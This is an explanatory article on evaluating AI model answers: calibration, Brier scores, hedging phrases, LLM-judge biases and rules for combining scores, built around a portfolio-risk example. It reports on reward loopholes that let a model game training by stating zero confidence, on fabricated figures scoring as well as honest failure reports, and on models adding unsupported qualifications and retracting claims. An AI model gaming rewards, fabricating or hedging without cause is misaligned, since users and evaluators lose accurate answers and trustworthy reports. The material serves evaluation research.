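Here *nₘ* is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *n* is the total.

The Brier score treats each answer separately. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

*Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²*

At 90% confidence, a correct answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the ten answers score (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. Lower is better on both measures, but they can disagree about which assistant is best:

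| Stated confidence on ten answers, six of them correct | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the six correct answers, 10% on the four wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The assistant that always claims 60% has perfect calibration, but its user can't tell which four answers to doubt. The assistant in the last row is slightly underconfident in its correct answers and slightly overconfident in its wrong ones. It is still by far the most useful, because its stated confidence separates the correct answers from the wrong ones.

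If an assistant's 90% claims were right 90% of the time, it would get six or fewer out of ten right only about 1.3% of the time, so a score that low is enough to raise suspicion. Smaller miscalibration takes more answers to detect. Even over 100 answers, an assistant whose 90% claims are perfectly calibrated could easily get anywhere from 84% to 96% right.

### Why one answer can't show calibration

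If an assistant states 90% confidence in a single answer, the gap between its confidence and the outcome is 0.10 when the answer is right and 0.90 when it is wrong. A correct answer has a gap of zero only if the assistant claims complete certainty, so scoring single answers by this gap would reward overconfidence. A wrong answer is also weak evidence of poor calibration, since a well-calibrated assistant's 90% claims are wrong one time in ten.

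The evaluator can't check "low-risk" against an outcome. If the account lost 10% next year, some people would say the verdict was wrong, and others would say low-risk portfolios sometimes lose 10%.

An evaluator can still compare the wording with the evidence, one claim at a time, without assigning probabilities. The tool returned 7%, so the assistant can state that figure plainly. The record covers one year, so any statement about next year needs a caveat that it rests on a single year of data.

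She can also ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) do this with 20 extra responses in *MetaFaith*. An LLM judge checks each claim in the original answer against each extra response and gives an inconsistency score of 0 if the response supports the claim, 0.5 if it doesn't settle it, and 1 if it contradicts it. The model's confidence in the claim is 1 minus the average score. If 16 of the 20 extra responses call the portfolio low-risk, two give no verdict and two call it high-risk, confidence in "low-risk" is 1 − (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/20 = 0.85. The flat wording therefore overstates the model's confidence a little.

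Disagreement between the runs is a good reason to doubt a flat statement, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the statement is right. If the holdings tool has missed a stock split, all 20 replies will repeat its wrong figure, and the method will give that figure a confidence of 1. The replies may also share a mistake in reasoning, such as treating low volatility as proof of low risk.

Liu and colleagues compared confidence measured this way with how firmly the models worded their claims, then checked whether a closer match went with better calibration or Brier scores. Half of the 32 correlations, two for each of 16 models, were weaker than 0.25. In all but one of the stronger correlations, a closer match went with larger errors. A model's wording can therefore reflect its own consistency without reflecting how often it is right.

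### What search and code do to confidence

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of tool access on the accuracy of an assistant's confidence depended on the tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, under three conditions: answering from memory, using a tool because the prompt told it to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good results.

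They then took the questions that the model got wrong in all three settings and averaged the confidence it had stated. Since every one of these answers is wrong, lower is better:

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, by prompt | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
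| AIME 2024 (competition math) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (math problems) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. The changes were largest in the trained versions, so training may explain some of the effect, but the prompt alone moved confidence in the same direction on all five sets. The improvement with code was modest, and the model was still badly overconfident, averaging 87% confidence on answers that were all wrong.

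Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, and the passages often share words with the question. The model may therefore state high confidence because it searched and found text, even when the text doesn't support its answer. This explanation fits the results, but other differences between factual questions and math problems could also have contributed.

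The brokerage tools don't fit neatly into either group. Xuan and colleagues group API queries with search, and calculators and database queries with code, but the portfolio assistant fetches exact figures through an API. Their explanation is more helpful here than their categories. The volatility tool can return a timeout error, but its output doesn't show that volatility is a poor measure of this portfolio's risk, so a clean "7%" could easily make the assistant overconfident in its verdict.

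### Rewarding honest confidence

The proposed remedy is to train the model to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, and to reward both the answer and the confidence. An obvious reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error in the stated confidence. But the model can then avoid any penalty for wrong answers by always stating zero confidence, since at zero confidence a correct answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong answer also earns 0.

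Xuan and colleagues close the loophole by keeping the two cases apart. If *q* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

*1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)* for a correct answer, and

*−β₂q²* for a wrong one.

With both weights set to 1, a correct answer at 90% confidence earns 1.99 and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. A correct answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one earns at most 0. When the weights are equal, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right.

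Here is how the 3-billion-parameter model did on Natural Questions after training with each reward:

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 |
| Correct answers minus squared error | 22.3% | 0.091 |
| Separated rewards | 45.5% | 0.303 |

The middle row has the lowest calibration error, but accuracy fell by almost half. The separated rewards kept accuracy and removed a good part of the error, but the remaining error is as large as in the example of ten answers at 90%. For the agents that ran code, the same training cut the error on AIME 2024 from 0.692 to 0.573, which is still very high. Xuan and colleagues trained only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on questions with short answers, and they say they don't know how the effect changes with size.

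### Search and frontier models

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models gave probabilities for 150 events on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on outcomes such as elections and economic figures. Each model forecast every event at five points in time, with and without web search.

The researchers compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price, using

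*Skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score)*

A positive skill score means the model beat the market. Search raised the overall skill of all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59. But it lowered skill in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point, and for seven of the ten models on political events. Without search, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics, with a skill of −0.005. With search, its skill fell to −0.484, a Brier score 48% worse than the market's. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and politics covers only 30 events, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

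These results are consistent with the finding about small models, because the Brier score measures something different from confidence on wrong answers. Suppose a model claims 90% confidence on every question and gets 20 of 100 right. With search, it claims 95% and gets 60 right. It is now surer of its wrong answers, but its Brier score improves from 0.65 to 0.36 because it makes half as many mistakes. TimeSeek shows that search usually makes frontier models better forecasters, but whether it also makes them surer when they are wrong remains open.

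### From hedging words to probabilities

Assistants rarely state a percentage unless asked. They write "probably" or "I think," so researchers measuring calibration have to turn those words into numbers.

In *MetaFaith*, an LLM judge splits the answer into claims and rates how decisively the answer states each one, from 0 to 1. In "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961," it would rate the claim about his birth lower than the one about his profession. The judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 for hedging phrases and 0.68 for longer texts. That is good enough to compare models over thousands of answers, but the rating of any one phrase could easily be wrong.

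Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human ratings on a larger scale. They had four language models write 40,000 hedged sentences, drew a random sample of 10,000, and had five people rate the confidence of each from 0 to 100. They discarded ratings too far from what the most careful raters gave to sentences of the same kind. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences kept the three ratings needed for the final test. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but with so many discarded, it seems that people also read hedges quite differently from one another.

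On the remaining sentences, a small model trained on human ratings was typically off by about 7 points out of 100, while GPT-5 with a simple prompt was off by about 14. The errors would surely be larger on sentences people disagreed about. When Tao and colleagues used the small model to score GPT-5-mini's answers to hard factual questions, they found a calibration error of 0.48. Telling GPT-5-mini to hedge when uncertain reduced this to 0.34.

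The same instruction helped only a little in *MetaFaith*. Without it, the 16 models from 2024 and 2025 often answered with almost no hedging, even when their repeated answers disagreed. On a scale where 1 means wording and consistency match perfectly, the models averaged 0.36 to 0.54 without the instruction and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each task.

A model might use "probably" differently from people but still consistently, in which case an evaluator could learn how much confidence the word indicates. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured each model's confidence from repeated answers, then averaged it across the sentences where a given phrase appeared. They used that average to predict the model's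 confidence whenever it used the phrase again.

For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average within the same set of questions but by 0.26 on a different set. So "probably" in a medical answer may reflect a different level of confidence than it does in a financial one. The predictions for Gemini 3.1 Pro were more accurate, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, partly because its phrases all stood for similar levels of confidence, which also makes them less informative.

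The models did rank their phrases fairly consistently across sets of questions, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. An evaluator can therefore give some weight to whether an assistant hedged but shouldn't read much into its choice of "likely" over "probably."

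### How likely, and how sure

The chance that something will happen is different from how well anyone knows that chance. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether language models can put both into words. They gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer. Each model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain," and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

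GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching the likelihood phrases to the numbers but only 0.37 for the certainty phrases, on which no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain," no matter how tightly the estimates clustered. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main cause.

The certainty scores may be too harsh. The scoring penalizes a model for leaving phrases unused, but "completely uncertain" would not have fit any of the sets of estimates, since even the widest had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its likelihood score.

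The answer about the portfolio needs to state both how likely a large loss is and how reliable that estimate is. The estimated chance of losing $17,500 or more within a year was about 0.6% using last year's figures and about 13% using a more typical volatility for the shares. "A loss that large is unlikely" is reasonable in both cases, but it doesn't tell the user how uncertain the estimate is. The assistant could add, "but that estimate rests on one calm year and could be far too low."

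### When a grader punishes caution

If graders mark hedged answers down, developers who train or choose assistants by those marks will end up with assistants that sound too sure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark, EMBER, to test whether LLM judges mark hedged answers down, both when grading one answer and when comparing two. All the judges, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers containing phrases that signal confidence or doubt, and the bias against doubt was stronger.

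A strict pass mark can magnify a judge's small bias against hedged answers. *EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as correct only if its factual accuracy is strong and its completeness is at least adequate. Suppose the reference answer is "7%" and the assistant writes "maybe 7%." Under a rule like this, if the judge lowers the accuracy grade from strong by one step because of "maybe," the answer fails, just as "17%" would.

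Whether "maybe" deserves a lower grade depends on the assistant's evidence. If the tool returned 7%, the assistant withheld something it knew by hedging, and a grader can fairly mark it down. But the reference answer's writer may have known more than the assistant. Suppose a user asks what share of her savings is in one company, and the reference, written from all her accounts, gives a definite 35%. An assistant that saw only one account and wrote "35%, if this is your only account" was right to hedge. A grader should therefore compare the hedge with the tool record, not with the tone of the reference.

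Some prompts try to prevent the bias. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tells its judge not to penalize a correct answer merely for being cautious, brief or hedged, and to give appropriate uncertainty a high score. This protects justified hedges, but a judge following it could also give full marks to "Volatility may have been somewhere around 7%" when the tool record settles the figure. A better instruction for tool-based answers would be: "For each hedge, identify what the tool record leaves uncertain. If the record settles the point, mark the hedge as unnecessary."

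### Qualifications that nobody needs

Unnecessary hedging has become a measurable habit in some recent models. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. It then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph, such as a doubt its authors hadn't raised.

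The original paragraphs analyzing results averaged 0.04 of these per 100 words. Claude Opus 5.5's revisions averaged 0.08, GPT-5.5's 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra's 1.30. Astra also retracted 7.9% of the original claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%.

The models' use of unsupported qualifications depended heavily on the prompt. None of the 12 models added any when asked only for polishing. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, brought Astra to about 80% of its peer-review level, and it added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The study concerns research papers, but a financial assistant might also add unsupported qualifications if a developer tells it to be careful about accuracy.

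Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students checked 58 of the original claims, most of which Astra had apparently retracted, against the full papers. They agreed that Astra had changed 48 of the claims, and both judged 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. The added qualifications were justified less often. Of the 60 they checked, from three models, both students called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

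AI reviewers still gave higher scores to paragraphs with qualifications. When Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifying words from revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 on a scale from 1 to 10. Part of the drop may be due to lost content, since it was larger when more words were removed.

This is the opposite of the bias that EMBER found, probably in large part because the tasks differ. A hedge on a factual question can look like a failure to give the right answer. These reviewers had to judge whether a paragraph's claims matched its evidence, which favors narrower claims. The models are also about two years apart. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an LLM judge will favor hedges or that it will penalize them. She can test the judge by having it grade the same replies with and without a hedge, including some hedges that the record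 justifies and some that it doesn't.

### What people do with a hedge

Four doctoral students also read Astra's revisions without knowing where they came from. They rated the versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.75 for the polished versions. They also thought the authors seemed less certain in the versions that addressed concerns, rating them 3.38 out of 5 instead of 4.35. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra qualifications made the authors seem less sure without any measured gain in understanding. However, four readers are too few to generalize from, and the two versions differed in more than their qualifications.

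Tao and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and colleagues in 2024 and Xu and colleagues in 2025 in which how confident an AI system appeared affected how much people relied on it. Tao and colleagues write that expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy on the task if they are reliable.

An invented example shows why reliability matters so much. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the user checks only the hedged ones:

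| Where the assistant hedges | Answers she checks | Errors she catches | Errors among the answers she trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on its wrong answers | 20 | 12 | 8 of 80 |
| On 20 answers at random | 20 | 4 | 16 of 80 |
| On every answer | 100 | 20 | None left |

The last row is best only if the user checks all 100 answers, which few people would do. A user who sees the same warning every time will probably stop reading it and catch no errors. In the middle row, she does as much work as in the first but catches a third as many errors. She might have been better off with no hedges, because then she wouldn't have assumed that the unhedged answers were safer.

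### Hedging the portfolio reply

There is something to be said for a general warning. A first-time user may not know that assistants make mistakes, and she should hear it once. Attached to every reply, though, a warning can't help her decide which replies to doubt. The evaluator can test a hedge by asking whether it would still fit if the tool record were different:

| Hedge | Would it fit a different record? | What the user can do with it |
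|---|---|---|
| "All investments carry risk, so this may not be accurate." | Yes, any record | Very little |
| "Volatility may have been around 7%." | Yes, one with an uncertain figure, which this one isn't | Waste time checking a correct number |
| "The 7% covers only one year, which may have been a calm one for the company's shares." | Only one with a similar gap | Look up how the shares moved in earlier years |
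| "I can see only the account you linked." | Only one that leaves out other accounts | Add in her other savings |

The last two identify the uncertain fact, so the user can investigate it. They also don't qualify the rest of the reply, so she can still rely on the 7% and the $35,000. A blanket disclaimer casts as much doubt on those figures as on the verdict.

A precise hedge can still distract from something more important. An assistant could describe the limits of one year's data perfectly and never mention the shares, so the evaluator still has to check for omissions. If nothing in the record supports a claim, the assistant should drop it instead of hedging it. The reply doesn't need a hedge for everything that could go wrong, however. One sentence about the single year of prices and half a sentence about the linked account are enough. A third caveat, such as one about yesterday's closing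 prices, would make those two easier to miss.

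## Combining the checks into one judgment

The evaluator now has several results for one reply: the share of vital items it conveys, the share of its claims that the tool record supports, and any places where the wording is more confident than the evidence justifies. Someone deciding whether to send the reply has to combine these into one verdict. Researchers do this in very different ways, and the same reply can pass under one rule and fail under another.

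### Three replies to score

Here are three replies to "How risky is my portfolio?":

| Reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "Your portfolio is low-risk. Its volatility over the past year was 7%, and most of it is in bonds and cash." |
| Full | "In the account you linked, at yesterday's closing prices, 35% of the money is in one company's shares. If they halved, you would lose $17,500. Volatility over the past year was 7%. That is a big risk if you need the money soon, and a smaller one if you can wait twenty years." |
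| Reassuring | The full reply, followed by "But the company's earnings are stable, so a fall like that is very unlikely." |

The original reply conveys two of the five vital items, and the record supports two of its three claims. The full reply conveys all five items, and the record supports all six of its claims, which are about the account, the price date, the 35%, the $17,500, the 7% and the verdict. The reassuring reply also conveys all five, but it adds two claims about matters the tools returned nothing on, so the record supports only six of its eight claims.

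A common way to combine two shares is the harmonic mean. With *C* for vital coverage and *S* for the support share, it is

*H = 2CS/(C + S)*

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two shares and is zero if either is zero. A reply that makes one true but irrelevant claim has *C* = 0 and *S* = 1, so it scores 0 rather than the 0.50 an ordinary average would give. The three replies score 0.50, 1.00 and 0.86.

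### Every required item or nothing

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, tested assistants that answer messages on a user's behalf, such as a request to confirm a hotel booking. They mainly wanted to know whether the replies gave away private facts, but they also checked whether each reply did its job. A reply's completeness is

*Completeness = Sat(c₁) × Sat(c₂) × … × Sat(cₙ)*

where *Sat* is 1 if the reply satisfies a required item and 0 if it doesn't. One miss makes the whole product zero.

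The required items come from the user's stored memories. Three language models judged whether each constraint in those memories mattered for each task, and the researchers settled the 36 disagreements among 660 constraint-task pairs by hand. In one case, a user had to confirm a conference trip with a noon checkout on Friday, when she had a meeting from 11:30 to 12:30. The meeting was the only required item, although most people would probably also mention her vegetarian diet.

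Across five models and two prompts, 90–98% of replies were complete. Those rates would be hard to reach with long lists. If an assistant conveys each item 95% of the time, independently of the others, it conveys every item in 77% of five-item lists and 36% of twenty-item lists.

Under this rule the original portfolio reply fails, and the other two pass. The rule doesn't distinguish a reply that misses one item from one that misses all of them. It also depends completely on the list. The full reply leaves out minor item F, the 65% in bonds and cash, so it would fail if the evaluator had called F vital.

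The completeness rule also ignores anything a reply adds. Huang and colleagues tell their judge not to consider whether the reply should have said more or less than required. That is reasonable in their test because they score privacy separately and warn against reading either score alone, since an assistant that reveals everything would complete every task. Similarly, an evaluator who used only the completeness rule on the portfolio would pass an assistant that included every fact and every guess.

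### A weighted score

Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, generated months of email for four invented workplaces and asked assistants questions about them, such as the current status of a project. A judge gives each answer five scores from 0 to 1:

| Score | How the judge calculates it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Reference points conveyed ÷ all reference points | 0.30 |
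| Soundness | 1 − (incorrect assertions ÷ all assertions) | 0.30 |
| Relevance | Relevant statements ÷ all statements | 0.15 |
| Faithfulness | (Supported claims + half the partly supported ones) ÷ all claims | 0.15 |
| Readability | A rating of clarity and structure | 0.10 |

The final score is the weighted sum. The researchers chose the weights based on their own sense of what matters, and they say other uses may need different weights.

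In the portfolio example, the vital items serve as the reference points, and all three replies get full marks for relevance and readability. The original then scores 0.77, or 0.67 if the judge decides that "low-risk" contradicts the reference. The full reply scores 1.00 and the reassuring reply 0.96. Soundness falls only for incorrect assertions, not for ones the judge can't verify, so the two invented claims reduce only faithfulness and together lower the overall score by less than 0.04.

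Every question in the study had an answer, so "I don't know" was never right, yet it could score 0.70 with a completeness of zero. Under the judge's instructions, it counts as sound and trivially relevant, and it reaches 0.70 if it also gets full marks for readability and faithfulness. The two assistants in the study averaged between 0.69 and 0.79 on the four workplaces, and two of their eight averages were below 0.70.

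Sutradhar and colleagues also collect a separate overall rating, which can't exceed 3 out of 5 if key information is missing. This rating sometimes reverses the ranking given by the weighted score. For one workplace, the assistant with the higher weighted score (0.755 against 0.710) had the lower overall rating (2.85 against 2.96). It was more complete than the other assistant but less accurate and less focused. On short questions, the two assistants' weighted scores were almost identical (0.765 and 0.766), even though one was clearly more complete and the other clearly more relevant, a difference that would matter to someone choosing between them.

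### Three separate verdicts

In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed a score to train a small model that finds and calls tools. Their judge uses three criteria. Quality is whether the answer delivers everything the user requested, in correct and usable form. Faithfulness is whether the tool results support the claims the answer attributes to them. Utility is whether the tool results contain enough evidence for the task, regardless of how the answer uses it.

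The judge can answer "yes," "partial" or "no," but only "yes" counts. The combination then determines the reward:

| Verdicts | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Yes" to all three | 1.5 |
| Faithful, with a "yes" to only one of the other two | 0.5 |
| Enough evidence, but unfaithful | 0 |
| Anything else | −0.5 |

All three portfolio replies draw on the same tool results, which were enough for the full reply, so utility is "yes" each time. The full reply scores 1.5. The original scores 0 because "low-risk" makes it unfaithful. The reassuring reply also scores 0 if the judge counts its added claims. But the instructions exclude claims that the answer doesn't present as coming from the tools, so if the judge reads the sentence about earnings as the assistant's general knowledge, the reply scores the full 1.5.

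Of the three rules, only this one can stop the reassuring reply from scoring well. But it gives a reward of 0 both to that reply and to the original, which omits the shares, and it would also give 0 to a reply with every figure wrong, so an editor can't tell from the reward what to fix.

The verdicts are also uncertain. On 100 examples that people had labeled, the judge agreed with them on 89% of quality verdicts, 83% of faithfulness verdicts and 81% of utility verdicts. It could have got all three right on between 53% and 81% of the examples, depending on how much its mistakes overlapped.

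| Reply | Harmonic mean | Every vital item | Weighted score | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | Fail | 0.77 | 0 |
| Full | 1.00 | Pass | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Reassuring | 0.86 | Pass | 0.96 | 0, or 1.5 if the judge ignores the added claims |

### When the last sentence cancels the warning

A score of 0.86 makes the reassuring reply look like a slightly flawed version of the full one, but it may be worth nothing to the user who plans to buy a house in March. If she has a 10% chance of losing $20,000 and selling costs $1,000, the full reply would lead her to sell, because the expected cost of keeping the shares is $2,000. If she instead reads the reassuring reply and takes "very unlikely" to mean 1%, she will put that expected cost at $200 and keep the shares, as she would have done if nobody had mentioned them.

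The claim might be true, but the estimates of that chance ranged from about 0.6% to about 13%, and the assistant had no earnings data to help it choose between them.

The harmonic mean does not reflect this because it gives every claim the same weight. Like the support share, it rises when an answer is padded. Adding two more true claims would raise the score to 0.89, even though the last sentence would still cancel the warning.

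An alternative is to fail any answer whose decisive claim is unsupported. A claim is decisive if the user would probably act differently without it. To apply the rule, the evaluator deletes the unsupported claims and asks whether the user's decision would change. Here are the results for the three replies and two others:

| Reply | Harmonic mean | Effect of deleting the unsupported claims | Result |
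|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | She loses the verdict she was relying on | Fail |
| Full | 1.00 | There are none to delete | Pass |
| Reassuring | 0.86 | She sells the shares | Fail |
| Full, plus "The bond fund holds only government bonds" | 0.92 | None, since she would keep the fund either way | Pass, with a correction |
| "Volatility over the past year was 7%" | 0.33 | There are none to delete | Pass |

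The last result is wrong because the reply omits four of the five vital items. An answer should therefore pass only if it conveys every vital item and makes no unsupported decisive claims.

The evaluator has to delete all the unsupported claims at once. If the reassuring reply had also ended with "so I wouldn't worry," deleting only one reassurance would leave the other in place, so neither would look decisive.

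Failing an answer for any unsupported claim makes the judgment too sensitive to the checker's mistakes, though it is the simpler rule. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 26% of sound answers with six claims. If only one claim decides the judgment, it will fail 5% of them.

The drawback is that someone has to judge what the user would do. A user with another $1 million may ignore the shares whatever the reply says about them. But the evaluator already made this judgment when listing the vital items, and a claim that undercuts a vital item will nearly always be decisive. If a decisive claim "could not be verified," for instance because the log is missing, the evaluator should withhold the verdict instead of failing the reply.

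### Does an honest failure report deserve credit?

Suppose both brokerage tools time out, and the assistant replies, "I couldn't read your account, so I can't tell you how risky your portfolio is." The reply is true but includes none of the vital items.

Yue and colleagues give an honest failure report −0.5, their lowest reward, and instruct their judge that it "is not task completion and must not receive completion credit." The one exception is when the user asked whether something exists or is available and the tools show conclusively that the answer is no. Sethi and colleagues, who tested what models do when a tool fails, label the same kind of reply correct behavior even though it doesn't give the requested value. They criticize benchmarks that score only the final answer for treating a fabrication and a truthful failure report alike.

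There is a good case for the stricter view. The user wanted to know about her portfolio and still doesn't. The tasks in Yue and colleagues' training are supposed to be achievable, and a failed call is often a reason to try again or look for another tool. If reporting failure earned a high score, a model might learn to stop at the first error. The weighted score gives "I don't know" 0.70, which shows how easily a rule can end up rewarding that.

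The argument against the rule is that the answer reward doesn't discourage fabrication when both tools stay down, which is when a model has the most reason to make something up. An invented "7%" then earns −0.5, the same as an honest report of the failure. Yue and colleagues train by comparing eight attempts at each task, so if four attempts reported the failure and four made up a figure, the answer reward would treat all eight the same. Mistakes by the judge could favor either kind of answer, but a fabrication that the judge accepts completely earns 1.5. The rule works better when the tools return enough evidence, because an incomplete but faithful answer earns 0.5 and an unfaithful one earns 0.

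Much of the dispute comes from using one score to measure both whether the user got what she asked for and whether the assistant behaved well. An evaluator can avoid this by recording the two separately, for example as "not delivered, honestly reported." If a training program needs a single score, a complete answer should earn the most, an honest report of failure less, and a fabrication the least. The honest report should earn less if the assistant never tried a tool that would have worked.

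The evaluator should also excuse only the omissions that the tool failure caused. If the volatility tool times out but the holdings tool works, the assistant can still describe the shares, the possible loss and the importance of timing. If it does, its vital coverage is 4/5, and the evaluator can note that it conveyed all four items it had data for. The evaluator should make no such allowance for a reply that gave up entirely.

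### Length

Long answers tend to score well, which is unsurprising because saying more is the surest way to raise coverage. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of about 0.20 to 0.28 between the length of a research report and its score on their criteria. They think this is partly because longer reports cover more. *RubricAtlas* (2026) also found that longer reports scored higher with both of its judges, but cautions that this doesn't show that length caused the higher scores.

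Limiting the length of answers helps separate length from content. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reran seven models on 24 research tasks with a target of 1,200 words. The models still differed in how much they covered, but their order changed somewhat. Not all of the models kept to the target, so it only partly removes the effect of length.

Another way is to add words without adding content. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge would call a tie. The table shows how often each judge chose the longer answer minus how often it chose the shorter:

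| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Claude chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one across 50 pairs, so its preference for brevity may be due to chance. In 25 other pairs, one answer was cut short and therefore less complete, and the five judges chose the complete one 88–100% of the time. Formatting affected most of the judges more than length did. Four of the five strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, while two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

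People like long answers too, so a fair test compares judges with people. According to *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses by 11.3 points more than human annotators did, while two small models favored them slightly less than the annotators did. When the annotators called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. These are mostly older or smaller models, and newer ones may behave differently.

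Giving the judge a reference answer seems to help. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six model configurations answered 24 exam questions and graded one another's answers against a rubric. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7, but writers who gave longer answers did not score higher overall, so length was probably a proxy for content.

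Lin then removed parts of the rubric for half of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 7.4% of full marks and cut agreement between judges from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable. No human graders took part, so the results show mainly that the judges were consistent. They still suggest that an evaluator should give the judge the list of vital items instead of asking which reply is more thorough.

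Long answers can be harder to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), four judges generally became less accurate on three of six datasets as the answers got longer. On a creative-writing dataset, accuracy did not decline with length, and some judges did better with longer texts.

More claims also mean more chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, a six-claim reply contains no unsupported claims about 89% of the time, and a thirty-claim reply about 55%. With the longer reply, the evaluator also has five times as many claims to check, and the user has to find the $35,000 in shares among two dozen facts that don't affect her decision.

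Once a reply conveys every vital item, it should include another sentence only if that sentence changes what the user does or how she understands one of those items. F passes that test for a user who would otherwise think all her money was at risk, but the dollar amount in the cash fund probably doesn't. An evaluator can also check her judge by doubling the length of the full reply without adding information and having the judge score both versions. If the longer one scores higher, the judge is rewarding length.
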